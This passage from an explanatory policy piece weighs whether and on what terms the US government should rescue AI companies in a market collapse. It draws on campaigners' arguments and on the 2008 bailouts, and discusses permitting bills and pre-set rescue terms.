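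The stock market is another source of pressure. A few technology companies with large AI businesses, including Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500 index, according to the Congressional Research Service. A collapse in their shares would reduce many households' retirement savings. Politicians might then support the industry without asking for anything in return, particularly just before an election.

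Several campaigners want politicians to rule out a rescue now. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project urges Democrats to reject public rescue money under any circumstances. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, asks policymakers to prepare to resist the companies' demands. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026) that Democrats could build a lasting majority if AI collapsed and they refused to save its leaders.

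If the government convincingly refused to rescue AI companies, lenders would be more careful and companies would have less reason to grow until they were too important to fail. Before 2008, investors lent to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at low interest rates because they expected a federal rescue, which came that year. But by refusing, the government would also lose its best opportunity to buy control, because a company accepts the strictest terms when nobody else will lend to it.

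The government can also help AI companies through measures that are not presented as a rescue. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) argues that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill before Congress, is full of favours for the AI industry. Faster permits would not guarantee a company's debts, but they would ease the fear of construction delays that hurt AI shares in November. If Congress grants them to everyone without conditions, it will support the companies' finances and gain no control in return, as with the tax write-off.

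Promises never to rescue anyone are also difficult to keep. In September 2008, officials refused to save the investment bank Lehman Brothers, then rescued AIG the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy. Congress could write the terms of any AI rescue in advance, including losses for shareholders and lenders and a government right to test the company's models that would continue after it had repaid the money. Officials could then insist on those terms even if companies didn't believe the government would refuse to rescue them.
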